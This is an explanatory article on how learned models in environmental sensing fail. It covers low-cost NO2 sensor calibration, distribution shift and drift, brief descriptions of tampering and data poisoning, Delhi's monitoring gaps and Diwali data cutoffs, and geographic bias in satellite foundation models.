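# Failure modes of learned models in environmental sensing: data bias and adversarial manipulation

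## How a learned sensing model works and where it can fail

Environmental sensing means measuring air, water, land and weather with instruments on the ground or in orbit. These instruments rarely measure the quantity people want directly. A gas sensor outputs a voltage, which must be converted into a concentration, and a satellite camera records brightness at a few wavelengths, which must be converted into a map of forest or smog. Engineers used to write these conversions by hand, as physical formulas or large simulations. Increasingly, learned models do the conversion instead. A learned model is a formula or program whose internal numbers a computer has fitted to past examples whose correct answers were known.

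A learned sensing model can fail because its training examples do not resemble the conditions in which it is used, or because someone falsifies the data that go into it. Either way, the output tends to look normal. A dead sensor's flat line is easy to spot, but if a badly fitted model reports 30 when the true value is 45, nobody can tell without a more accurate instrument at the same site.

The smallest system of this kind is a low-cost sensor for nitrogen dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from traffic and aggravates heart and lung disease. In *Using low-cost sensors to improve NO2 concentration maps derived from physico-chemical models*, Thulliez and Coron (2025) say these sensors are 10 to 100 times cheaper than an official monitoring station. Other models turn satellite images into maps of, for example, land cover or pollution. Among the largest systems are learned weather forecasting models.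 *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a global one that Google already runs operationally.

### One reading, from the street to a decision

The true quantity behind a roadside nitrogen dioxide reading is the concentration of the gas at the sensor's inlet, usually given in parts per billion (ppb). The sensing element is often an electrochemical cell. Gas seeps through a porous membrane into an electrolyte and reacts at an electrode, producing a current proportional to the amount of gas. Hayward, Martin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Low-Cost Air Quality Sensors* that other factors also affect the current. Heat alters the cell's sensitivity, a sudden change in humidity can cause a spike, and ozone reacts at the same electrical potential as nitrogen dioxide, so the cell gives one combined signal for both gases.

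In the portable system that Vikram, Collier-Oxandale and colleagues tested for *Evaluating and improving the reliability of gas-phase sensor system calibrations* (2019), an amplifier then strengthens the cell's faint signal and a converter turns the voltage into a digital number. The device sends that number by Bluetooth to a phone, or by Wi-Fi or the mobile network directly to a cloud database.

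A calibration model converts the sensor's raw signal, together with temperature and humidity, into a concentration. To build one, people run the sensor beside a reference instrument, a costly and well-maintained device whose readings they treat as correct. This is called co-location, and it usually lasts one to four weeks, according to *Evolving trends in application of low-cost air quality sensor networks* (Bagkis, Hassani and colleagues, 2025).

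Voltages can be converted to concentrations before or after the data crosses the network. Vikram and colleagues' devices can send raw voltages for conversion in the cloud, while Concas, Mineraud and colleagues (2019), in *Low-Cost Outdoor Air Quality Monitoring and Sensor Calibration*, expect very large networks to need a model light enough to run on the sensor itself. This choice affects security because it determines whether someone forging a message on the network would have to imitate a voltage or a finished concentration.

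Quality control removes readings that cannot be right or that come from a faulty unit. This step is poorly documented, and most of the studies that Concas and colleagues surveyed do not state what smoothing or filtering they applied. The data that reach the public often combine several sources. For Rouen in December 2022, Thulliez and Coron combined readings from ten low-cost sensors and four reference stations with a simulation of the city's air on a grid of 10-metre cells. This cut the map's root mean squared error, a standard measure of typical error, by about 12.4%.

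People act on the final readings. Vikram and colleagues mention a community network in Imperial County, California, whose readings can prompt families to keep children with asthma indoors. Bagkis and colleagues note that EU Directive 2024/2881 allows low-cost sensors to supply "indicative" measurements, which authorities may use to assess whether an area complies with pollution limits.

The same chain applies to a satellite map. The true quantity is what covers a patch of ground or is in the air above it, the sensing element is a detector in orbit, and a model trained on locations where the answer is known replaces the calibration model. Rasp and colleagues use a rainfall product of this kind, in which a separate learned model, PARDIG, estimates hourly rainfall from satellite data after training on sparse measurements from a radar in space.

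Maps made by learned models cover far more ground than anyone has checked. The usual test holds out random points, which overstates the maps' accuracy because each test point has close neighbours in the training set. Spatial cross-validation holds out whole areas instead. The area of applicability is the part of a map where conditions are similar enough to the training data for the measured test error to apply.

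Weather forecasting adds a step because most learned forecasts still start from an analysis, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). An analysis is an estimate of the state of the atmosphere that weather centres produce by combining many observations with a short forecast, a process called data assimilation. WeatherNext 3 uses two analyses six hours apart, plus recent hourly images from geostationary satellites, to produce 64 alternative forecasts out to 15 days. Analyses have known biases, especially in rainfall and surface temperature, and a model trained only on analyses inherits them. A few systems, such as GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather, aim to forecast directly from observations. This removes the inherited bias but also removes a step at which weather centres compare each observation with a physical forecast.

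### The gas-sensor formula and what replaces it

The simplest useful calibration model for the nitrogen dioxide cell corrects for temperature alone:

P = (V − V0 − (T − Tref)·k) / S

P is the concentration in ppb, and V is the cell's voltage in millivolts (mV). V0 is the baseline, or zero offset, which is the voltage in clean air at the reference temperature Tref. T is the air temperature in °C, k is the change in baseline in mV per °C, and S is the sensitivity in mV per ppb.

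With the invented values V = 240, V0 = 225, T = 30, Tref = 20, k = 0.75 and S = 0.25, the voltage is 15 mV above the baseline. The temperature is 10 degrees above the reference, which accounts for 7.5 mV of the difference. The remaining 7.5 mV is due to the gas, so the estimated concentration is 7.5 / 0.25 = 30 ppb. Without the temperature term, the estimate would have been 60 ppb.

Manufacturers' equations have a similar structure. The equation for a common Alphasense cell, given in *Enhanced Ambient Sensing Environment*, subtracts a zero offset and then a scaled signal from an auxiliary electrode. That electrode has no contact with the outside air, so in theory it responds to the weather and not to the gas. Still, *Improving the Quality of Measurements Made by Alphasense NO2 Non-Reference Sensors* reports that the long-term error of factory formulas can reach 150% or more, and that they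 give negative concentrations in some situations.

A learned model keeps the inputs and lets the co-location data set the numbers. The plainest version appears in *Development and Evaluation of A Novel and Cost-Effective Approach*:

P = aV + bT + cRH + d

Here RH is relative humidity in per cent. Multiplied out, the earlier formula is a special case of this one, with a = 1/S, b = −k/S, c = 0 and d = (k·Tref − V0)/S. With the invented values, a is 4, b is −3 and d is −840, and 4 × 240 − 3 × 30 − 840 again gives 30 ppb. A manufacturer supplies S, V0 and k for each cell, whereas a computer fits a, b, c and d so that the output matches the reference instrument as closely as possible during co-location.

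*Impact Analysis of Temperature and Humidity Conditions on Electrochemical Sensor Response* models both the sensitivity and the baseline as varying with temperature and humidity, so one extra millivolt can mean a different amount of gas on a hot day than on a cold one. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and neural networks don't assume a fixed equation, so they can fit almost any pattern in the data.

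Some of those patterns have little to do with the sensor. Tancev and Pascale (2020), in *The Relocation Problem of Field Calibrated Low-Cost Sensor Systems*, trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network on half a year of hourly data from a busy street in an Italian city. The models estimated four quantities, including benzene, for which the device had no sensor. Their benzene estimates were still the most accurate of the four. The pollutants on that street rose and fell together, so the models could infer benzene from the other signals. The models had learned how pollutants varied together on that street as much as how the sensors responded to them, which is why a correction can fail when the sensor is moved.

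### Random error and systematic error

Thulliez and Coron write their sensor model in the other direction, from gas to signal, and this makes it easier to see where errors sit:

Z = β + αC + γY + ε

Z is the sensor's signal, C is the true concentration, Y is the device's other readings, such as temperature, and ε is random error, which averages zero and varies from moment to moment. Wrong values of β, α or γ cause systematic error, which pushes readings in the same direction for as long as the conditions last.

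Averaging reduces noise but not drift. Vikram and colleagues report that their nitrogen dioxide sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 7.5 ppb, while the levels they observed over six months ranged from 0 to 35 ppb. A single reading is therefore nearly useless, but the mean of 25 independent readings has a noise of only 7.5/√25, or 1.5 ppb. If the baseline in the worked example drifts up by 2 mV, however, every reading is 8 ppb too high, and averaging even a million readings leaves that error unchanged.

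In Rouen, one sensor's signal fell by about 0.3 mV partway through the month. Voltage in that type of sensor falls as nitrogen dioxide rises, so a fixed calibration would have shown a false rise in nitrogen dioxide.

### When conditions move away from the training data

Training data can have systematic errors of their own, such as sampling bias, which arises when the data over-represent some places, times or conditions. Part of WeatherNext 3 trains on surface observations, including those from about 5,000 airport weather stations and some 15,000 stations in dense regional networks, mostly in Europe and North America. Rasp and colleagues noticed strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude seas. They greatly reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations, with values taken from the analyses. Presumably this also reintroduces the analyses'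 own errors where there are few real stations to correct them.

Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The joint distribution p(x, y) of the inputs x and the quantity to estimate, y, can be factored as p(x)·p(y|x) or as p(y)·p(x|y), and shifts can differ in which factor changes.

Sometimes the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relationship between inputs and output, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a nitrogen dioxide sensor may be co-located with a reference instrument in winter and then used in July. Hayward and colleagues report that a cell's sensitivity falls linearly with temperature up to 30 °C and departs from that line at higher temperatures, so a correction fitted to the cool months is unreliable in a heatwave. The cell's physics has not changed, but the model has no data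 from that range.

The frequency of outcomes, p(y), can also change while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a satellite model correctly flags 90% of pixels where forest has been cleared and wrongly flags 5% of intact ones. In a training set where half the pixels are cleared, about 95% of its flags are correct. In a region where only 2% are cleared, the same error rates mean that about 27% of its flags are correct, because there are far more intact pixels to misclassify.

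The relation between inputs and answer, p(y|x), can also change, so that the same inputs correspond to a different answer. If newer engines on that Italian street gave off less benzene for the same amount of nitrogen dioxide, the trained models would keep applying the old ratio. Software updates can have the same effect. ECMWF, the European weather centre whose analyses feed WeatherNext 3, introduced a new version of its own model on 12 May 2026. After that, the same weather could yield a somewhat different analysis. Rasp and colleagues prepared for the change by including the new version's experimental output, from January onwards, in the training data.

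Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the quantity it estimates. It is easy to confuse with sensor drift, a gradual change in an instrument's response to the same true value. Electrodes age, electrolyte evaporates and dust clogs the membrane, and Hayward and colleagues report that the resulting baseline shift can cause significant bias within a few weeks. Concas and colleagues use "concept drift" only for changes outside the device, such as clean-air policies or forest fires.

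Sensor drift and a change in the surroundings can look alike in the data, since in both cases the voltage that used to mean 30 ppb no longer does. *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning* (2026) accordingly treats an ageing detector as a case of distribution shift. But the two problems need different remedies, and placing a fresh sensor of the same type beside the old one helps show which has occurred. If the old sensor has drifted, their readings disagree. If the surroundings have changed, the fresh sensor is wrong in the same way when used with the same calibration model.

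Shifts also differ in speed. For *Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring*, Yun, Ahn and colleagues (2026) collected six months of readings at five indoor locations. They tested calibration separately against slow drift and abrupt, event-driven shifts, and reported strong performance on both.

### When somebody changes the data

An attacker can produce many of the same symptoms on purpose, and it helps to sort attacks by the link at which they enter.

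Tampering is physical interference with an instrument or with the air, water or surface next to it, so it acts at the start of the chain. If somebody cleans the air around an inlet, every later link works correctly, but the sampled air is not what people are breathing. Fabricated readings enter at the network. They are false data made to look like a real sensor's measurements, and the sensor may not exist.

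Data poisoning corrupts the data used to train or recalibrate a model. Suppose interference made the reference instrument read 10 ppb low throughout a co-location. The fitted constant d would be 10 ppb too low, and the sensor would keep reading 10 ppb low long after the interference had stopped.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, computed to produce a large error in its output. The linear gas formula leaves little room for this, because a 1 mV change in input moves the answer by only 4 ppb. Satellite and weather models take in a vast number of values, and many tiny changes that push the output in the same direction can add up, so both satellite maps and weather forecasts are possible targets.

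How much these attacks matter to an operator depends on the threat model, a description of who might attack the system, what they want, what they can reach and what they know. An attacker with white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model's structure and parameters, can calculate a perturbation directly. A factory manager who resents the monitor on the site's fence probably can't do that calculation but can physically reach the monitor's inlet.

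Several failures share a first symptom, so the last column below narrows the search more often than it settles it.

| Failure | Place in the chain | First sign for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Sensing element, electronics | Readings scatter around a steady value, less so after averaging |
| Wrong offset or sensitivity | Calibration model | A persistent gap from a reference instrument |
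| Sensor drift | Sensing element | A gap from the reference or from neighbours that grows over weeks |
| Sampling bias | Training data | Good overall test scores, large errors in certain places or seasons |
| Shift in the inputs | Input to the calibration or mapping model | Temperatures, humidities or pixel values outside the training range |
| Shift in the frequency of outcomes | True quantity | Spot checks find far more false alarms than the test predicted |
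| Concept drift | Relation between the inputs and the true quantity | Many healthy sensors go wrong together |
| Tampering | True quantity, sensing element | One station departs from its neighbours without a weather or traffic cause |
| Fabricated readings | Network | Data that are too regular, or that come from a device nobody can find |
| Data poisoning | Training or recalibration data | A step in the output just after recalibration, or no sign at all |
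| Adversarial perturbation | Input to the mapping or forecasting model | Inputs look normal while the output conflicts with an independent source |

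## Checking what the training data leave out

An audit of training data begins with a written description of where and when people will use the model. For example, an operator might collect training data by placing a nitrogen dioxide sensor next to a reference monitor beside a main road from December to February, then plan to hang forty similar sensors on lampposts across the city all year. The operator has to consider July, side streets and parks, because the training data include no measurements from them.

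The next step is to list the conditions that affect the reading. For this sensor, they include temperature, humidity, ozone and the mix of pollution sources nearby. The mix matters because the models trained on one Italian street relied partly on how pollutants there rose and fell together. For a satellite map, the list would include vegetation, soil, season and land use.

The operator then compares how often each condition occurs in the training data and in the area of use. Here is the comparison for temperature, with invented figures:

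| Air temperature | Share of training hours | Share of hours in use | Average test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 °C | 60% | 25% | 3 ppb |
| 10 to 20 °C | 40% | 45% | 5 ppb |
| 20 to 30 °C | 0% | 25% | Unknown |
| Above 30 °C | 0% | 5% | Unknown |

The average error over the training hours is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5, or 3.8 ppb. Weighting the same two errors by hours of use gives (0.25 × 3 + 0.45 × 5) / 0.70, or about 4.3 ppb, which covers only 70% of the year. Weighting can correct for a condition that is too rare in the training data, but not for one that is absent.

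Checking one condition at a time can miss combinations that are absent from the data. A data set with warm dry days and cool humid days may cover the full range of both temperature and humidity but contain no warm humid days. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five bands of temperature, five of humidity, four seasons and four types of land use make 400 combinations, and a four-week co-location yields only 672 hourly readings. The operator therefore has to choose the few conditions known to matter most for the sensor. Rare extremes need separate tests, because even well-matched data contain few of them.

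### Places without monitors

Training data contain no measurements from places without instruments. Official monitors supply many of the reference readings that models learn from, so gaps in the official network also affect the training data.

In the United States these gaps are growing. In September 2026, the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight reported in *America's air monitors are disappearing. So is your power to expose polluters* that the number of government air monitors had fallen by nearly half in 20 years. Federal grants for the network fell by more than 35% over two decades, after adjusting for inflation. Nelson Roque of Penn State, who co-authored a 2025 study of the network, told Floodlight that nearly six in ten US counties have no public air monitor. The share of Americans who live far from a monitor may be different, because county populations vary widely.

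A monitor may also measure the wrong chemicals. Floodlight looked at 100 of the largest industrial polluters in Kentucky, Louisiana, Ohio and West Virginia and checked whether any government monitor in the same state measured the chemical each released most. For 71 of them, no monitor did. A learned model could still estimate such a chemical from other pollutants, but there would be no local readings of that chemical to train it on or to check its estimates against.

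Gaps by income and race are harder to establish from these figures. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Black and low-income people bear a disproportionate share of the elevated cancer risks from toxic air pollutants. A missing monitor therefore matters more in their neighbourhoods, but the difference in risk does not show where monitors are located. *Trust in foundation models and GenAI* (McKenzie, Janowicz and Kessler, 2025) gives denser air sampling in affluent communities as an example of social bias in training data, but does not measure it.

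An operator can check which local areas the training data leave out by measuring the distance from each census district to the nearest training instrument, then comparing the distances by income, race and land use. It makes sense to do this separately for official monitors and community sensors, because agencies choose the sites for official monitors, while community sensors tend to go where someone has the money and interest to install one.

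Community sensors could fill some of the gaps. The Louisiana Environmental Action Network had a $500,000 federal grant to monitor 27 pollution hot spots, but it had reached only four when the Trump administration cancelled the grant in 2025. Lawmakers in Louisiana, Ohio and Kentucky have barred regulators from using air data for enforcement unless the data meet EPA-approved standards. The Louisiana Chemistry Association, which helped draft Louisiana's law, says it protects data quality and points out that residents may still monitor the air for their own information.

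### New stations and a lower average in Delhi

Delhi has one of the densest monitoring networks in India, but for years most of its stations stood in the centre and south. The Centre for Science and Environment found that 31% of residents lived within 2 km of a station, according to The Indian Express' *With 6 more AQI monitoring stations, Delhi tops all cities*. Coverage was poor in the outer districts, where the population is growing fast.

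On 13 October 2026 the city opened 13 more stations, mostly on its edge, bringing the total to 59. An audit would recommend filling this kind of gap. But India's Central Pollution Control Board (CPCB) calculates the city's air quality index as a plain average of the stations' indices, so adding stations in cleaner spots lowers the city's index even if the air stays the same.

On Friday 6 November the official index was 382. Hindustan Times' *New stations on periphery may be clouding AQI data in Delhi* calculated that it would have been 393 without the 13 new stations. From these two figures it is possible to work out what the new stations must have read on average. If there are N stations in all and the new ones average x, then:

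382N = 393(N − 13) + 13x

x = 393 − 11N/13

With N = 59, x is about 343, or 50 points below the average of the other 46 stations. Because the two published figures are rounded, this estimate could be off by about four points either way. At 10 am that day, the official index was about 390, or about 402 without the new stations. With those numbers, the same formula gives 348, close to the newspaper's own figure of about 350 for the new stations.

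The difference mattered because "severe", the worst category, starts just above 400. At 4 pm, when the CPCB issues its daily figure, the air was "very poor" with or without the new stations. But from 7 am to noon, the older stations alone would have put the city in the severe category.

Hindustan Times also checked whether the new stations read low for their location. For each hour from 20 to 27 October, it used the six nearest older stations to predict each new station's reading of PM2.5 (particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across). Twelve of the 13 new stations read below the prediction, and overall the 13 read about 35% lower than their neighbours. The gap stayed between 31% and 42% when the newspaper changed the set of neighbours or looked only at the most polluted days. Distance from the centre doesn't explain the gap, since nine of ten older stations on the outskirts were in the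 more polluted half of the network.

Two explanations remain. The air immediately around the new monitors may be cleaner, since several stand on school grounds and their median distance from a main road is 2.2 km, compared with 0.9 km for the older stations. Or the new instruments may be reading low. Calibration records and site inspections would help to distinguish between the two. Inspectors could check the sites against the CPCB's existing rules, which, according to Hindustan Times' *Population, 20m from trees, open on 3 of 4 sides*, include placing monitors 3 to 10 metres above the ground and well back from walls and busy roads.

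A senior Delhi official said the sites were meant to cover neglected areas, not to raise or lower the index. Saurabh Bharadwaj, an opposition politician, alleged that the government chose green, open sites to lower the average. Hindustan Times reported that he also accused the government of having water sprayed around stations in polluted areas. The analysis of the readings shows that the new stations read low, but it can't establish why the sites were chosen.

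Neither 382 nor 393 is clearly the right number for the city. The older stations under-represent the outskirts, and a plain average gives a station the same weight whether ten thousand or half a million people live around it. The jump in the index is a more immediate danger for a learned model, because a model trained on data from before and after October 2026 would fit the change in the station network as if it were a change in air quality. The operator can avoid this by training on individual stations or by averaging over a fixed set of them.

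### Readings that disappear when pollution peaks

Two days later the same network lost its highest readings. On Sunday 8 November, the festival of Diwali, firecracker smoke built up through the evening. NDTV's *Experts Explain Why Delhi's Air Quality Monitors Went Blank On Diwali Night* reports a count of stations without readings by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air: seven at 10 pm, 23 at 11 pm, 29 at midnight and 36 of the 59 at 1 am.

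Gaps in sensor data are common and often harmless, because a station that loses power at random still records a fair sample of hours. Gaps bias the data when the chance of losing a reading depends on its value, which statisticians call "missing not at random". Three comparisons from Hindustan Times' *Delhi pollution monitors went dark as AQI surged on Diwali* show how an auditor can detect this.

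One way to check missing readings is to look at the other instruments at the same site. At 1 am, 38 of 39 long-standing stations sent a nitrogen dioxide reading, so those 38 had power and a working connection, but only 13 of the 39 sent a PM2.5 reading. Another way is to compare the number of gaps with the number on an ordinary night. Between 10 pm and 6 am, these stations lost 42% of their hourly PM2.5 readings, compared with 7% on earlier nights that season.

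Checking the last value before each gap also helps. Of the 43 stations with a gap that night, 23 had last reported 800 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) or more. At one of them, North Campus, the level climbed from 291 at 8 pm to 999 at 10 pm, and then the record went blank. The highest value in the CPCB's records for the night was exactly 1,000.0, which suggests a ceiling.

The Delhi Pollution Control Committee, which runs most of the stations, later released the readings missing from its own stations. Each of the 125 readings covered one station for one hour, and all were above 1,000 µg/m³. The highest was 3,744 µg/m³.

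Hindustan Times' *PM2.5 readings of 1K+ excluded from AQI* reports the explanation the CPCB gave on 10 November. Its automated validation treats hourly readings above 1,000 µg/m³ as out of range and leaves them out of the index, because particle analysers were calibrated only up to that level when the index began in 2015. In Outlook India's *CPCB Explains Blank Diwali AQI Readings In Delhi*, a ministry source confirmed that the complete data exist. The CPCB's account fits the 125 recovered readings better than an earlier claim by Anil Gupta, a member of both pollution bodies, that the stations stop giving a reading above 999.

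In an archived copy of the CPCB's live feed, 29 of the 39 stations had at least one hour above 1,000 at Diwali in 2025, which remains unexplained. If the rule dates from 2015, the board must have changed how it applies the rule or publishes the data. The records had many gaps that year too, and Hindustan Times' *As pollution soared on Diwali night, Delhi's air monitors fail* found that only nine of the 39 stations had a continuous record over 36 hours.

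Bharadwaj alleged that the government had shut the stations down. The stations kept reporting nitrogen dioxide steadily, which is evidence against a shutdown, and Gupta denied any deliberate action. An automatic cut-off can produce the whole pattern without anyone intervening that night, but that doesn't explain why the board kept an outdated limit for so long.

The missing hours lowered the official index for the following day to 344. With the recovered readings it would have been about 360, and that is a minimum because two other operators' gaps remain unfilled. The index understates the loss because it is capped at 500. In the CPCB's records, the worst hour averaged 547 µg/m³ across the eight stations with a full night of data, compared with 1,480 µg/m³ across 22 stations when the recovered readings are included.

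The effect on a single station can be much larger. The CPCB requires only 16 hours of data out of 24 to calculate a pollutant's part of the index. If a station measures 250 µg/m³ for 16 hours and 1,500 for the other eight, the true daily average is 667. Deleting the eight worst hours lowers the calculated average to 250, and the published figure doesn't show the difference.

Mathew reports in *As Delhi’s air turned toxic on Diwali, 45 monitoring stations had missing* that Manoj Kumar of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air recommends flagging such hours and entering 1,000 as a lower bound. In the invented example, this raises the average to 500, which is still too low but much closer to the true average. The published record contains no hour above 1,000, so a model trained on it would underestimate pollution on festival nights.

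Some gaps in Delhi had other causes. Mathew reports that on Diwali, sulphur dioxide had 253 missing hourly readings and PM2.5 had only 55. An auditor therefore has to repeat the comparisons for each pollutant and ask the network's operator for the readings that validation removed.

### Geographic gaps in satellite models

Many satellite maps now start from a foundation model, a large network that its developers pre-train on a vast collection of mostly unlabelled images. The user then adapts the model to a task with a much smaller set of labelled examples. Both training sets need auditing, but the user controls only the second.

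Developers have chosen pre-training images in very different ways. The first version of Prithvi used images from only the contiguous United States, while CROMA used images from areas within 50 km of the world's largest cities. To find out how much this choice matters, Purohit, Muhawenayo and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?*, pre-trained two models on five geographic mixes and compared them with versions that had no pre-training.

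They tested Presto, which works from a time series of satellite measurements for one pixel, on telling cropland from other land. They tested SatCLIP, which takes only a latitude and longitude, on naming the biome, a broad ecological zone such as desert or boreal forest. They ran each test 50 times with 100 labelled examples per continent. The table gives F1 scores for the weakest and strongest continent in each task under uniform sampling. F1 combines missed and false detections into one number, with 1 as the best possible score.

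| Pre-training data | Cropland, Africa | Cropland, North America | Biomes, Asia | Biomes, Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Uniform over all land | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Balanced by continent | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Balanced by biome | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Intact forest only | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Near large cities | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

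In Asia, SatCLIP did worse after pre-training on forest data alone than with no pre-training. But once the data covered the whole world, balancing them by continent or biome made almost no difference, and the gaps between continents stayed at about 0.1 for cropland and 0.17 for biomes. Some of these gaps may arise because the task is harder in certain places. Purohit and colleagues also found that the differences between pre-training mixes shrank considerably when they used thousands of labelled examples, so collecting local labels may help a user more than looking for a model pre-trained on better-balanced data.

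Average scores by continent can hide smaller patches of error. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEOBS*, propose scores that measure how unevenly a model's mistakes are spread over the map. For three of the scores, they divide a region into patches (squares, rings or compass sectors) and compare the share of correct answers in each patch with the share in the whole region:

score = Σ (nₖ/n) · [p ln(p/pₖ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − pₖ))]

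Here n is the number of test points in the region and p is the share of correct answers, while nₖ and pₖ are the same quantities for patch k. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in a region with two equal halves. The score is 0 if it is right 80% of the time in each half, and about 0.035 if it is right 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. A model that is wrong half the time everywhere also scores 0, so the score is useful only alongside the accuracy.

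Wang and colleagues applied the scores to eight models and eight data sets. They conclude that foundation models have much lower geographic bias than models built for one task, but their figures are mixed. On fMoW, a worldwide set of satellite images of buildings and land use, the task-specific models scored around 14 with square patches. On a version of fMoW made with a different satellite, the foundation model SatMAE scored about 2, while CROMA, another foundation model, scored 61 after fine-tuning and 153 without it. The regions in the second test were also a fifth as wide, so the scores from the two tests aren't cleanly comparable.

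*FairRSFM* (Hossain, Vaghasiya and colleagues, October 2026), a newer benchmark, compares results between biomes by sorting the test images of four data sets into six groups of biomes. It tests three foundation models, leaving them unchanged and training only a small final stage for each task. Prithvi-EO-2.0, a later version of Prithvi, scored 91% overall on a European land-cover task and 84% in its worst group. On a second European task, where each image can have several labels, it scored 60% overall and 46% in its worst group. It scored 27% overall and 18% in its worst group on crop types in South Africa.

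The group with the fewest training images did not always have the worst score. On the second European task, Prithvi-EO-2.0 did worst on grassland and scrub, which had 6,291 training images, and better on dense evergreen forest, which had 356. The forest score is based on 14 test images, but the result still suggests that counting training examples is not enough to judge coverage.

Hossain and colleagues also tried three remedies, none of which was best throughout. Two give more weight in training to the groups where the model does badly, and the third removes the features that distinguish one biome from another. On the first European task, one of the weighting methods raised SatMAE's worst-group score from 74% to 90% but lowered its overall score by about 3 points. Removing biome features raised Prithvi-EO-2.0's worst-group score from 46% to 50% on the second task, but on a global land-cover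 task it lowered the worst-group score from 34% to 31%.

The two bias studies also reached different results for SatMAE. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it had some of the lowest bias scores of any model, including on EuroSAT, the data set behind the first European task. In FairRSFM, it had the largest gap of the three models on that task, scoring 94% overall and 74% in the worst group. Both results can be true because Wang and colleagues look for uneven errors within regions some 60 km in radius, while FairRSFM compares biomes that may be a thousand kilometres apart. The worst group also had only 25 test images, so each image made up 4% of the group.

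## Calibrating a sensor so that the correction still holds after it is moved

A low-cost sensor typically spends a few weeks beside a reference instrument and then a year or more somewhere else. This co-location is the operator's best chance to collect data under the conditions that an audit has found missing. The length, season and site of the co-location, along with the model's inputs, all affect whether the calibration will still work after the move. How the operator splits the data for testing affects whether anyone notices a bad model in time.

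### Planning the co-location

A co-location should last at least until extra hours stop improving the model. *Machine learning calibration of low-cost NO2 and PM10 sensors* (Nowack, Konstantinovskiy and colleagues, 2021) looked for that point using 21 sensor units beside a reference station in London. Ordinary linear regression did much worse with fewer than 400 hours of training data, while a random forest and Gaussian process regression, a method that fits smooth curves, did well with fewer than 300. By 600 hours, or 25 days, the methods performed about equally well. On the Italian street that Tancev and Pascale studied, accuracy levelled off only after about 1,600 hours, or two months, although the team that collected those data had claimed two weeks would be enough.

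All these figures come from tests at the training site. A longer co-location prepares the model for other conditions only if the weather and pollution change during that time. The sensor also ages during the co-location.

The best time to co-locate a sensor is the season in which it will be used. If the sensor will run all year, the operator can repeat the co-location in contrasting seasons or leave one unit at the reference station throughout.

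The reference site should have similar pollution sources to the places where the sensors will go, and its pollution levels should cover the range expected there. If the only choice is between a cleaner and a dirtier site, the London results below favour the dirtier one. Two contrasting sites are better still, because a pattern that holds at one may not hold at the other.

Signals that correct a known physical effect on the sensor are usually worth including as inputs. Nowack and colleagues compared sets of inputs by R², a score that is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for a model no better than always giving the average, and negative for a worse one. Two nitrogen dioxide sensors costing about £5 each scored around 0 on their own, and the best £45 sensor scored just under 0.5. Adding signals for nitric oxide, ozone, temperature and humidity brought the £45 sensor close to the 0.75 to 0.81 that the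 machine learning methods reached with every signal.

Adding inputs can also reduce accuracy. When Nowack and colleagues expanded 15 signals into 45 inputs by adding mathematical transformations of each, the R² of ordinary linear regression dropped to about 0.2, because 600 hours of data were too few to estimate 45 coefficients reliably. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, avoided this drop.

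Some inputs raise the test score by giving the model information about the site instead of the sensor. Adding the previous hour's signal raised the best R² to 0.84, but Nowack and colleagues left it out of their later tests because they wanted a sensor they could move. The hour of the day would carry a similar risk, since a model could use it to learn when rush hour occurs on one street.

The last choice is how to split the data for testing. Consecutive hours resemble each other, so a random split can inflate the score. Nowack and colleagues instead trained on each unit's first 600 hours and tested on the next 220. However, a single block may cover only one spell of weather.

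Frischmon, Porter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating machine learning model performance in a two-step colocation process*, tested models on two separate blocks of data, each a tenth of the record and half a record apart, and repeated this with 20 different starting points. One target was the total concentration of volatile organic compounds (VOCs), carbon-based gases that come from fuels, solvents and vegetation. For this target, each model's root mean squared error was typically 40 to 50 ppb but varied by 25 to 35 ppb depending on the split. The choice of test weeks mattered more than the choice of model. The result from a single split may reflect luck, so it makes sense for operators to report the range over many splits.

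### Why a good correction fails at a new site

Weather can mislead a calibration model in the same way as the correlated pollutants did on the Italian street. On cold, still mornings, traffic fumes stay near the ground, so a model may learn to use low temperature as a stand-in for high nitrogen dioxide.

This invented example places the nitrogen dioxide cell from the earlier worked example at two sites, with the same baseline and sensitivity. At site A, the concentration happens to fall by exactly 2 ppb for each degree of warming. Site B has a different pattern. The last three columns give the estimates, in ppb, from three possible calibration formulas, where V is the voltage and T the temperature.

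| Site | Temperature | True level | Voltage | 4V − 3T − 840 | 60 − 2T | 1860 − 8V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 °C | 50 ppb | 226.25 mV | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A | 10 °C | 40 ppb | 227.50 mV | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A | 15 °C | 30 ppb | 228.75 mV | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 5 °C | 30 ppb | 221.25 mV | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| B | 15 °C | 50 ppb | 233.75 mV | 50 | 30 | −10 |

All three formulas fit site A perfectly, so a computer can't choose between them using the data from that site. But only 4V − 3T − 840 describes the cell. The formula 60 − 2T doesn't use the cell's voltage, and 1860 − 8V implies that the voltage falls as the gas level rises, when the two actually rise together.

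Both temperatures and both concentrations at site B also occurred at site A, so only their combinations are new. The formula 60 − 2T has an average error of zero at site B because it gives values 20 ppb too high on the cold day and 20 ppb too low on the warm one. One cold day with moderate pollution during the co-location would have ruled out both wrong formulas.

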